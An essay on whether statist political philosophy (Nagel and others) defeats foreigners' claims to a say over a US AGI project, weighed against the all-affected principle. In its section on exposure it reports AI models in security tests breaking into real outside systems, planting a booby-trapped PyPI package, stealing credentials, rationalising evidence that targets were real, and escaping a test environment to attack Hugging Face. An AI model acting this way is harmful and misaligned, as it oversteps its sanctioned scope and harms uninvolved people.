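# Statist Objections to Foreigners' Claims to a Say over a National AGI Project

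## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Suppose that the United States government controls the project that builds it first. Officials in Washington would then make choices that affect whether a schoolteacher in Busan, South Korea, keeps her job, how well her country can defend itself, and perhaps whether she lives. An American who dislikes those choices can vote against the president and the members of Congress behind them. Neither the teacher nor a Canadian living an hour from the border can do that, and neither can move anywhere beyond the project's reach.

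Political philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs her. Cosmopolitans argue that she has a claim to influence the project because she is exposed to its effects. They often appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Statists reply that governments owe democratic accountability only to people who share the state, and that outsiders have a claim to humane treatment instead. Most of the philosophers on both sides wrote without considering AI, so applying their positions to an AGI project requires an inference they did not make.

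### Who builds frontier AI, and who controls it

The teacher's case is hypothetical in one respect, since the US government does not run an AGI project as of December 2026. Private companies build the most capable models, and most of the leading companies fall under US jurisdiction. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. China is the only close rival. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run models, and China had 15 percent. Those figures are old for this field, but no third country was close at the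 time.

The government's present role is to coordinate. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, and it raises the same question for foreigners as AGI does. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the Force has no statutory authority or budget. Several of the big labs have also signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, which has no penalties or timeline and which no European company was asked to sign.

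Government review of new models before release is voluntary too. Trump's June 2 order asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review but did not require it (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By August officials had drafted a framework for vetting models. They planned to show it only to the companies that might take part, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

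A single government project is still only a proposal, though it has serious backers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. An essay on Schneier on Security, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), argues for turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors abandon them. *Soft Nationalization* argues that none of this is likely, and that Washington will instead tighten its control over private labs one policy at a time. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to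 recommend what the federal role should be, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

A strategic technology project is a technology programme that a state runs, funds or protects because it expects to gain security or power from it. A Manhattan Project for AGI would qualify, and so would a private lab that the US government protects from rivals and regulators to preserve the national lead.

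The teacher can complain about the act of a foreign state if the US government builds AGI, or about the act of a company that a foreign state could stop but doesn't if the government lets companies build it. Americans cannot vote out OpenAI's board either, but, unlike her, they elect a government that has legal power over the company and has shown it will put pressure on AI companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while, as Segal notes, its model was supporting US military operations in Iran. The question of foreigners' standing is therefore partly about what a state may let its companies do to people who have no part in choosing its government.

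### Three kinds of exposure

Most plainly, the project could affect her by harming her through accident or misuse. A small version of this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers all over the world install Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's credentials and used them to get further in. The model had not chosen this company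 as a target and did not know that it existed.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' aims and conduct. In September it disclosed a fourth break-in and judged the incidents more harshly, finding that its models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. The damage was slight next to what people fear from AGI. But a public registry serves computers in Busan and Boston alike, so harm that spreads through one can reach people wherever they vote. Responsibility can also cross borders. While Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, was testing models, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident Report*. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, so the developer was American and the tester British.

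Countries can become economically and militarily dependent on others without any accident. According to Segal, middle powers such as South Korea hope to excel in some part of the AI supply chain so that they rely less on Washington and Beijing. If AI starts to speed up its own development, these countries may never catch up. Segal also points out that the labs could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes, for example.

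In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for its defence, but the providers could not tell an attack from the response to one, so it used a freely available Chinese model instead. A country whose hospitals and air defences run on someone else's AI would have the same problem on a larger scale, and the supplier could still cut off whatever access its government had negotiated.

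The teacher could also come under the project's power. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes a technology that could give "an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it". At the extreme, this would be a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states. Nobody knows whether such a lead is attainable. If it is, the teacher risks much more than losing a supplier, because the holder could control what her government does and, through it, what she does.

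These exposures may support different claims. If a stray model wrecks someone's database, that person has an obvious claim to damages, but a much less obvious claim to a vote. Dependence looks at first like ordinary trade, and buyers do not normally get a vote in the seller's country. Subjection to another's power seems closer to being governed, which is the usual starting point of arguments for democracy.

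### A ladder of claims

"Foreigners deserve a say" can mean almost anything until someone specifies the claim. The teacher might assert any of six, in rising order of what they demand from the project:

1. Not to be harmed. The project must not kill or injure her, or put her in unreasonable danger.
2. To be compensated. If the project does harm her, somebody must make good the loss.
3. To be informed. She can find out what dangers the project poses, and when something has gone wrong, early enough to protect herself.
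4. To be heard and answered. She can object before the decision, and the people who decide must reply to her objection with reasons.
5. To vote. Her preference counts toward the outcome, though she may lose.
6. To veto. The project cannot go ahead without her agreement.

Humane treatment ends at the third rung. It means respecting a person's basic rights and vital interests, without entitling them to influence the decision. A project could contain its dangers, pay for its damage and publish every incident without taking any interest in what Koreans think of it. A say begins at the fourth rung, where somebody has a duty to take a foreigner's view into account and answer it. A consultation whose organisers may discard the replies unread lets her speak but doesn't entitle her to any influence.

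Foreigners today have little even on the lower rungs, such as a right to be informed. A July 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government, about the attack on Hugging Face. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own* argues that European law did impose a duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office on the maker of one of the models involved, because that model was on sale in Europe. Even on that reading, the report goes to officials in Brussels, and a teacher in Busan still isn't told.

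Having influence is also different from being entitled to it. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models from frontier labs, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover. Europeans have this influence because the labs want to sell in their large, rich market. That doesn't settle the moral question of whether people in a small, poor country, who are just as exposed but have no such market, are entitled to anything similar.

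The first rung has to be a claim against *unreasonable* danger. If it were a right against any risk without consent, every exposed person could stop the project, and the weakest claim on the ladder would become the strongest. But someone must decide what is reasonable, and if the project's own government always decides, the teacher has a motive to climb to the fourth rung.

These claims may also belong to either states or individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) distinguishes international justice, which concerns what states owe one another, from global justice, which concerns what human beings owe one another. South Korea's government might win a veto over some use of AGI without ever asking the teacher's opinion, or a public inquiry might hear her directly even though her government has no say.

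### Distribution and accountability

Statism is the view that the demands of justice or democracy at issue hold only among people who share a state. Cosmopolitanism is the view that they hold, in principle, among all human beings. Neither view implies that foreigners matter less as human beings. Statists generally accept humanitarian duties, such as not killing and relieving extreme need, which everyone has toward every person regardless of shared institutions. Nationalists differ from statists in tying the demands of justice or democracy to a shared nation, with its culture and attachments, rather than to a shared state.

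The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a problem as one of global justice if, among other possibilities, actions traceable to one state harm residents of another. An AGI project that endangers Koreans would easily meet this test. The teacher's complaint is therefore a matter of global justice, but the test doesn't determine how much say over the project she is owed.

The teacher's claim to a say is about democratic accountability, meaning whether those who wield power must answer to her for how they use it. Much of the literature that people cite here is instead about distribution, or who has a claim to what share of wealth and opportunity. The modern debate about distribution grew out of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and its difference principle, which holds that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls applied this principle within a single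 society.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) recounts, Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge answered Rawls that world trade is also a scheme of cooperation, so his principle should apply worldwide. Brian Barry objected that trade does not create that kind of relationship, citing the spice trade, which never united East and West. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel tied distributive principles to the need to justify a state's coercion of its own people. These arguments all concern distributive shares. According to the same entry, some cosmopolitans deliberately separated Rawls's economic principles from his political ones because the world as a whole has no polity in which a person could hold democratic rights.

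The two kinds of duty are easy to separate in the case of AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and ordinary Americans would get dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards, as Lichtenberg reports. The dividends are a form of distribution and the votes a form of accountability, and the bill gives both only to Americans. Congress could send the teacher a cheque every year without giving her any part in decisions, or give her a hearing without sending her any money.

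A philosopher can therefore be a statist about distributing wealth and a cosmopolitan about giving foreigners a hearing. An argument that Koreans have no claim to an equal share of American wealth does not by itself show that they have no claim to an answer when an American project endangers them. Likewise, a cosmopolitan argument for sharing AI's profits worldwide does not by itself support sharing control. The lack of a world polity is an objection to a global vote, because a vote needs an electorate and rules for counting. It is a much weaker objection to a hearing, which the US government could already grant to foreigners under its own law.

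## The case for giving everyone exposed a say

The cosmopolitan case starts from a rule of Roman private law. The emperor Justinian's law code, about fifteen centuries old, includes a maxim that the political theorists Archon Fung and Sean Gray translate in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Democratic theorists began using the maxim only in the last several decades, to decide who should take part in a public decision.

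The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970). He wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he saw that this one had odd consequences. Two neighbours might qualify to vote on zoning but only one on schools. People who paid more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because American politics was bound to affect his country profoundly.

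According to Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Dahl took the friend's proposal seriously, adding that "the real absurdity" was the lack of any system of government that represented the interest the two peoples shared. The proposal sounds absurd partly because it covers everything on an American ballot. Zimmermann (2017), in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the principle supports people's right to take part only in the particular decisions that affect them. On that reading, the friend could claim a say over an American trade embargo on his country, but not over American school budgets.

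### From the affected to the possibly affected

Dahl left open who counts as affected. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin found that the obvious answer, the people whom the decision actually affects, is circular. Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a chemical plant upwind of a neighbouring town. The neighbours are affected only if the plant is built, so nobody can tell whether they should have a vote until the result is known, and the result depends on who votes.

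Goodin's solution was to include everyone the decision could possibly affect, whatever the outcome. Since almost any government could do something that affects almost anyone, he concluded that the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere" (quoted in Fung).

Goodin later tried to explain why that conclusion seems strange in "Proximity Principle, Adieu", his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). People who live near one another usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and over more matters than with strangers, so they have good reason to live under common rules and vote on them together. In an isolated society such as Japan before Commodore Perry's arrival, an electorate defined by territory would have included everyone affected and nobody else. But Goodin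 argues that distance was only ever a proxy for those dealings and is now a poor one, because states wage war and dump farm surpluses far from home. He would leave local matters to local voters and give outsiders a vote only on matters that cross the border.

He also suspects that resistance to the idea protects a privilege. Middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to extend it to workers. He may be right, but a view held for selfish reasons can still be correct, and statists have arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives.

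### Why exposure might earn a say

Many things affect people without giving them a right to decide anything, so the principle needs a justification. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, appeal to personal autonomy. They argue that people should direct their own lives and, where a decision has to be collective, should at least share in making it.

Zimmermann argues that a person excluded from a decision has no democratic means of making the decision-makers consider her interests, so she is vulnerable even if they happen to treat her well. Her exclusion also denies her public recognition as an equal. And the decision-makers know less about her interests than they would if she could speak.

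Zimmermann was not writing about AGI, but two of these points apply easily to the schoolteacher in Busan. A careful American project might never hurt her, yet her safety would depend on its staying careful, and she could do nothing if it stopped. Officials in Washington are also unlikely to know which Korean hospitals or power stations would fail if a model misbehaved. The point about recognition is weaker in her case, because Zimmermann describes it as recognition of a person's equal status *in a democratic state*, and statists dispute that a Korean has any such status in the American one.

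### The gun in Texas

Fung and Gray test the principle on a story from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan builds an enormous gun in Texas and uses it to fire sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the earth. Some regions get a milder climate or escape rising seas, while others get more frequent and more severe storms. Texas doesn't object because it is so libertarian, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice.

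Fung and Gray then suppose instead that the United States is well governed, and that Americans judge that they will gain on balance and back McHooligan. Even then, the people who get the storms have no say. In the novel, foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because they have no democratic way to protect their interests. The all-affected principle implies that everyone in the world should have a say, because the scheme changes everyone's climate.

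How much say a farmer in the path of the storms gets depends on the version of the principle. Fung and Gray list six points on which versions differ. One is which organisations the principle covers. Dahl applied it to governments, so the farmer would have a claim against Washington for allowing the gun, while wider versions would give her a claim against McHooligan himself. Versions also differ on what counts as a decision. This could be only the decision to fire, or also the background that made it possible, such as the fortune that let one man buy the gun.

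Influence can also take different forms. A person affected by a decision might have a vote, standing to speak in a council, or, more weakly, the protection of a rule that makes decision-makers review what they are doing to her. Fung accepts even more indirect forms, such as social norms that lead the people in charge to look after her interests without hearing from her. That makes the principle easier to satisfy, but perhaps too easy. A statist could agree that Americans should have laws and norms that protect foreigners, because that is only humane treatment.

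Influence may be equal for everyone above some threshold, or it may grow with the stakes, as when a school's parent-teacher association admits parents and teachers but not the rest of the town. "Affected" may cover any interest the scheme could touch, or only important ones. Theorists also differ in how they use the principle. Some use it to flag possible problems that need investigating, others use it to judge institutions, and the most ambitious treat it as the foundation of democracy.

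### Applying the argument to AGI

Neither Goodin's argument nor the Texas example was about AI. Extended to an American AGI project, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The US government decides whether to build AGI, how fast and with what safeguards, or lets companies decide.
2. If the project goes badly wrong, it could kill or permanently disempower people anywhere.
3. Everyone has a vital interest in staying alive and in not losing control of their life.
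4. People should be able to influence decisions that could affect their vital interests.
5. So people everywhere should be able to influence the project.

The second premise is factual. According to New Humanist, AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 percent if governments do not regulate it strongly. These estimates are judgments, and other experts think the danger is far smaller. But the argument requires only a real possibility, and human extinction would kill people in every country.

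The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so about 96 percent of the people exposed to a global catastrophe live in other countries. Almost none of them can vote in American elections. The share of people without a vote is somewhat higher than 96 percent, since the 340 million include children and foreign residents. If the survey's 5 percent were right, building superintelligence would kill or disempower about 410 million people in expectation, about 393 million of them outside the United States.

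An American might reply that Americans have more at stake in their own project, and so should have more influence over it. Angell and Huseby would accept the principle that influence should grow with stakes. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one person and slightly to the other two. With equal votes, the two who barely care defeat every proposal. If votes are weighted by stakes, each person prevails on the proposal that could transform their life. Angell and Huseby think this protects autonomy better than one person, one vote.

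But weighting by stakes gives Americans little extra influence over a risk of extinction, because a Korean loses as much by dying as an American does. Americans would probably gain more than most foreigners from a successful project, through jobs, tax revenue and military power, which would give them some extra weight. For Americans to hold a majority, though, the average American's stake would have to be more than 23 times the average foreigner's. Shareholders in AI companies couldn't easily claim that much extra weight either, since Angell and Huseby deny that whoever has the most money at stake must have the strongest interest.

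The argument is about who should have influence over the project, whatever they would do with it. It doesn't show that the rest of the world would vote against the project. People in poor countries might want AGI's medical benefits badly enough to accept the risk, and a decision to slow down would affect them too. The argument also doesn't establish which rung on the ladder of claims foreigners are entitled to. A hearing that officials must respond to would give them some influence, and the five steps don't show that they are owed a vote or a veto.

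The argument is also much harder to apply to harms short of catastrophe. If the teacher loses her job to AGI, or her country comes to depend on American suppliers, the effect on her is plainly serious, but people in other countries may suffer much less, or may gain. Someone would then have to decide whose interests are important enough to count and how much weight each should get.

### How people make the argument about AI now

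Writers on AI have reached similar conclusions, often without formal philosophical arguments. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people", a complaint Americans could make as well as foreigners. Another of Torres's essays, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), opens with an epigraph from Sam Altman, who says that if he weren't part of the effort himself, he would ask why the people behind it "get to decide what happens to me".

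Vashistha (2026) argues in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that as Washington and Beijing compete, the rest of the world has "little say" in how AI is built, tested and governed. The democratic problem would be worse if Beijing built AGI first. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so the share of the world's people with no electoral control over the project would be 100 percent, up from 96 percent if the US built it.

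These writers want quite different things. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a South African column from February 2026, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. Consent, taken literally, would go further and give every person a veto. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a submission to the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance, wants people across the world to help shape decisions about AI, and warns that governance will otherwise lack legitimacy. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes an immediate online consultation through the chatbots that a billion people already use. Unless somebody has a duty to respond to what people say, that consultation would be a very large opinion poll.

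Academic work on AI has also drawn on the principle. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites Dahl in arguing that people should help decide how AI systems use data and pursue objectives, since those systems already influence loans and university admissions. But it frames this as a right of citizens, which leaves the teacher's position unclear. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) addresses an earlier stage, arguing that the people whose futures AGI will shape most take no part in defining what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. It also argues that essays presenting AGI as the next stage of history leave out slower or differently governed futures. If that's right, a hearing on safeguards alone would come too late, because the decision to build would already have been made.

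### Objections from within democratic theory

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a simple case refuted the principle that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, along with anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but Nozick argued that no one would suggest she and the four men vote on it.

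Fung replies by limiting the principle to organisations. He argues that a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests. This excludes the suitors, but it doesn't explain why a private individual should be exempt. Goodin's chapter offers a better explanation, though he doesn't discuss Nozick there. Democratic authority doesn't extend to a person's private sphere, so the woman's compatriots have no more right to vote on her marriage than foreigners do. Her case shows that some choices belong to one person alone, but it doesn't support the claim that a choice belongs to all Americans and to nobody else.

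The suitors also stand to lose something none of them had a claim to, whereas the teacher could lose her life. Private liberty doesn't normally include putting strangers in serious danger, which weakens any claim by an AI company that its research is a private matter too. A statist could best use Nozick by arguing that a whole people has its own protected sphere, which is close to the worry about self-determination that Anna Stilz raises in Fung and Gray's volume.

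Circularity is harder to deal with. Goodin escapes it by including everyone possibly affected, but this makes the principle useless for its original purpose, which was to mark where one electorate ends and another begins. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes this criticism, while holding that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one.

Fung thinks Goodin gave up too quickly on using actual effects to decide who gets a say. He imagines two towns that share a border and leave each other alone, so that each can vote separately without wronging the other. If the first town starts building power plants that send toxins into the second, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first. The boundary of who gets a say moves as the effects do, so nobody has to fix it permanently in advance. He admits that there will be periods when people suffer effects they have no influence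 over, and the scheme is attractive only if those periods are short.

That works for toxins, since residents can object to the first plant before anyone builds the second. It works badly for AGI, because if the first serious effect on foreigners is a catastrophe, they would gain their say too late for it to help them. So the teacher needs something closer to Goodin's version, in which a possible effect is enough. The usual drawback of that version also matters less here, because the principle doesn't have to divide the world into electorates, only to settle who may influence one project that could kill anyone. Still, almost any research could conceivably end in disaster, so a workable version needs a probability threshold, and people will disagree about where to set it.

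Many defenders of the principle limit it further, to vital interests. Mark Warren, in the same collection as Goodin, counts effects on self-development and self-determination, including effects on food, shelter, education and security, but not missing a new film because the cinema is full. Zimmermann counts wellbeing and autonomy, and excludes trivial or unreasonable preferences. By either standard, the teacher has a claim if the project could kill her or place her under somebody's domination, and probably if it could destroy her livelihood, but she has none if she merely dislikes songs written by AI.

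Narrowing the principle makes it far more plausible, but statists can then reply that strict safety law and compensation would protect a short list of vital interests directly. Zimmermann answers that a benevolent dictator could do that much, and a democrat would still be dissatisfied because people would have no fair part in deciding how to protect their interests. She allows, however, that the right kind of participation depends on how a decision affects someone, and that a vote is not always the best kind. Her argument therefore supports giving the teacher some form of say more strongly than it supports giving the teacher a vote. It also assumes that the democrat's complaint applies to people outside the state, which a statist will deny.

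The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which would give a say only to those subject to a government's laws or coercion. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, treat it as the other classic answer to who should vote. Whether it excludes the teacher depends on whether exposing her to danger counts as governing her.

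## Nagel's argument that justice presupposes a shared state

The most criticized statist argument comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that the gap between rich and poor countries is not unjust in the way that a similar gap inside one country would be, because the demand for socioeconomic equality arises only among people who share a sovereign state. His critics Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel sum up his thesis in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) as the claim that there is no justice outside the state.

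Nagel calls this view the political conception of justice and contrasts it with cosmopolitanism. Like other statists, he accepts humanitarian duties toward everyone and some human rights that hold under any government. But on his view the teacher in Busan could not complain of injustice merely because Americans are richer than she is. Whether his reasoning also defeats her claim to a say over an American AGI project is a separate question.

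### The argument step by step

Nagel's reasoning has roughly this shape:

1. Justice requires a whole population to follow common rules, and people will do so reliably only under a sovereign that can enforce them.
2. A state is such a sovereign, and people do not join it voluntarily.
3. A state makes and enforces its rules in its members' name, and expects them to uphold the rules even when they disagree.
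4. Members are therefore both the subjects of the rules and their supposed authors, which makes them responsible for the inequalities that the rules permit.
5. This double role entitles members to demand a justification that treats them as equals, and nothing else does.
6. Foreigners do not have this role, and no world state exists to give it to everyone.
7. So people owe socioeconomic justice to those who share their state, and not to the rest of humanity.

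*Justice, Authority, and the World Order* (Walton 2009) traces the claim about enforcement to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that rules serving everyone's interest would hold only if people could count on each other to obey them. A shopkeeper who pays his taxes while all his rivals cheat will soon go out of business. Nagel extended the point to people with unselfish motives, since a few defectors can unravel a whole system. He wrote that steady compliance needs "the external incentive provided by the sovereign" (pp. 115–116).

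This shows that justice is hard to achieve without a sovereign, but not that nobody has a claim to it. *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) draws this distinction while discussing a similar argument about Rawls. Justice may need an institution for claims to exist at all, or only to satisfy claims people already have. A village without a fire brigade still has a reason to put out fires, and therefore a reason to form a brigade. If a sovereign is like the fire brigade, the lack of a world state is a problem for people to fix and doesn't cancel anyone's claim.

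Nagel goes on to argue that the claims themselves don't exist between people of different states. His starting point is that citizenship is compulsory. A chess club can have whatever rules it likes, because people who dislike them can leave. But Nagel says of citizenship that "Without being given a choice, we are assigned a role" in a particular society (p. 129; quoted in Kime 2008, *The accident of where one is born is just that, an accident*). He holds institutions to a higher standard when people cannot choose whether to join them (p. 133).

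Nagel thinks justice applies only when a government that compels its members also claims to act for them, and expects them to obey, pay and cooperate because the law is theirs. He calls them "putative joint authors" of the system that coerces them (p. 128). An American who voted against every law still counts as a putative author, because the government claims to speak for her too.

Whether an American baby is born to rich or poor parents is luck, but American property law, tax law and school funding turn that luck into different lives, and the government enforces those laws in the name of rich and poor children alike. Each child has, in Nagel's words, "standing to ask why we should accept" such inequalities (p. 129, quoted in Pomona College's 2018 course notes, *Nagel on Global Justice*). A baby born to poor parents in Busan has had the same bad luck, but the American government did not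 pass its tax code in her name. Even the reviewer for the libertarian *Mises Review*, who had thought it impossible, conceded that Nagel had made sense of why Rawls objects to undeserved inequality only within a society.

The Pomona lecturer, agreeing with a student, could not see what being responsible for a society's rules has to do with reducing undeserved inequality. In *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, Miklosi (2016) argues that if undeserved inequality is bad in itself, it is also bad between Americans and Koreans, and if it isn't bad in itself, just being responsible for it can't make it bad.

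Nagel's defenders can answer that some wrongs exist only within a relationship. A mother who gives one of her children meat and the other only bread wrongs the second child, but she wrongs neither if a child down the street eats better than both. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* (Lowry, 2008) describes Nagel's position as an extension of the idea that relatives and friends have special duties to one another. This answer works fairly well for inequality but not for danger. Death is bad for the teacher whatever her relationship to the people who cause it, so she can ask Americans to justify putting her at risk without sharing a state with them.

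### Two meanings of "political"

Nagel names Rawls as the leading example of a political conception of justice. The label is confusing because Rawls used the same phrase for something else. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called a conception of justice political if its defence does not rest on a contested view of how people should live. A devout Catholic and an atheist could both accept such a conception for their own reasons. Rawls contrasted it with "comprehensive" liberalism, whose supporters defend freedom by arguing, like Kant or Mill, that an autonomous life is the only dignified life or the best one.

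Rawls uses "political" to describe how a philosopher justifies principles of justice, while Nagel uses it to describe whom those principles cover. Lowry shows that a theory can be political in Nagel's sense but not in Rawls's. Nagel counts Ronald Dworkin as a fellow holder of the political conception (pp. 120–121), but Dworkin's liberalism is openly comprehensive. Lowry thinks that a theory cannot be political in Rawls's sense but not in Nagel's, because a theory that starts from the idea of citizens cooperating in one society, as Rawls's does, has no wider idea of a person to whom anyone could owe equality. Martha Nussbaum says that her own cosmopolitan theory is political in Rawls's sense, but Lowry is not convinced. Either way, showing that governments cannot stay neutral about the good life would refute Rawls on that point but would not affect Nagel's claim about borders.

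### From a fair share to a say

The teacher's demand for influence over the project has a longer history than the demand for equal shares. In *Rawls and Liberalism*, Nagel describes how liberals, starting with John Locke, first cared about personal freedom and political equality, and only later extended the same concern to social and economic structures. Accountability for political power belongs to the older concern, so a limit on the demand for social and economic equality doesn't automatically apply to it.

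Both may still apply only within a state's borders. To show that they do, a statist has to add the premise that a government owes a say to the people in whose name it exercises power, and to nobody else. That premise contains two claims, and each needs its own argument. Abizadeh finds a similar gap in the work of Michael Blake, another statist. Blake argues that state coercion is enough to trigger demands of justice, but this doesn't show that nothing else could trigger them.

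It is plausible that people should have a say over what a government does in their name. A client has to live with any deal a lawyer negotiates in the client's name, so the client gets to give the instructions. Likewise, if officials build AGI in Americans' name, and Americans pay for it and share the blame for any disaster, Americans should be able to direct the officials.

Even so, the double role that Nagel describes entitles people to a justification, which is not the same as a vote. A wise king could treat all his subjects as equals and explain every law to them without holding an election. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* separates the two further, arguing that a government can be tyrannical even when its lawmaking is fair and egalitarian and the people consent to it. On that view, officials act in people's name only if the rules they make count as the people's own, and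 an election doesn't guarantee this.

Much then depends on what makes somebody an author of the law. Walton finds three possible answers in Nagel's article. One is that people have authorised their government, for instance by electing it. Walton objects that this leaves out everyone under a dictatorship. It would also make the statist's extended argument circular, since the teacher would have no say because she isn't an author, and wouldn't be an author because she has no say.

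Nagel's wording better fits the idea that people are authors because a government claims a right to rule them and expects them to obey as a matter of duty. He restricts justice to "a form of organization that claims political legitimacy" (p. 140). This reading avoids the circularity because the US government claims this authority over Americans but not over Koreans, regardless of who can vote.

Walton prefers to say that a system engages people's will when they have no acceptable alternative to conforming to it. On this view, an outside body could engage foreigners' will whenever it leaves them no real choice but to conform. The teacher cannot escape the project's reach, but nobody is telling her to conform to anything, so it isn't clear whether the project would engage her will.

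The claim that governments owe a say to *nobody else* is harder to defend. The lawyer's example partly supports it, because the opposing party in a lawsuit cannot give the lawyer instructions. But that party can still put her case to a judge before anyone takes her house. The fact that a lawyer acts in a client's name determines who instructs the lawyer, but not who else must get a hearing. The same may be true of governments. If so, the premise would rule out giving foreigners a vote on an American project, but they could still be owed a hearing.

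Foreign residents raise a different problem. A Korean engineer living in California must obey American law and pay American taxes, and officials treat this as her duty, but she cannot vote for Congress. If being expected to comply makes her an author of the law, the premise entitles her to a say that the United States denies her. If only citizens can be authors, statists need a separate reason to draw the line at citizenship. The political scientist Ludvig Beckman instead ties democratic inclusion to being subject to a body's de facto authority, the authority it has in practice, so there is no need to ask in whose name the body acts.

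### What follows for an American AGI project

Nagel's premises, with the extra one, fit a government AGI project well. Congress would pay for the project with Americans' taxes and protect it with American law. Americans would have to accept the results and would share responsibility for them, so they could demand reasons and vote. Nobody would ask the teacher to obey, fund or support the project, and she would share no responsibility for it, so she would have no say. This is an inference from Nagel's argument, which was about economic inequality.

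Nagel's argument still applies if private companies build AGI, even though Americans do not author what OpenAI does. He thought that citizens could demand a justification for the laws behind private dealings, "not act by act, but for the system as a whole" (p. 130). Americans could therefore demand reasons for the laws that let the labs operate and for the lack of stricter ones, but the teacher still could not.

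This looks odd when the harm is death rather than inequality. An American taxpayer could question the project because she would share the blame if it killed people in Busan, but the people in Busan could not question it. Miklosi describes a corporation that seriously harms people, including some of its employees. The employees share responsibility for its actions, but nobody thinks this gives them priority for compensation. If anything, the victims who had no part in those actions have the more urgent claim.

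A statist can reply that a right to compensation doesn't include a right to control. People who live downstream of a factory can sue it for poisoning their water, but they can't elect its board. That is a good reason to think that harm alone doesn't earn anyone a vote in the organisation that causes it. But people downstream of an American factory can usually vote for legislators who regulate it. The teacher can't vote for legislators who regulate the project, because she and the project don't share a state. The statist uses the lack of a shared state to explain why she has no say, but it also means she needs one more than the people downstream do.

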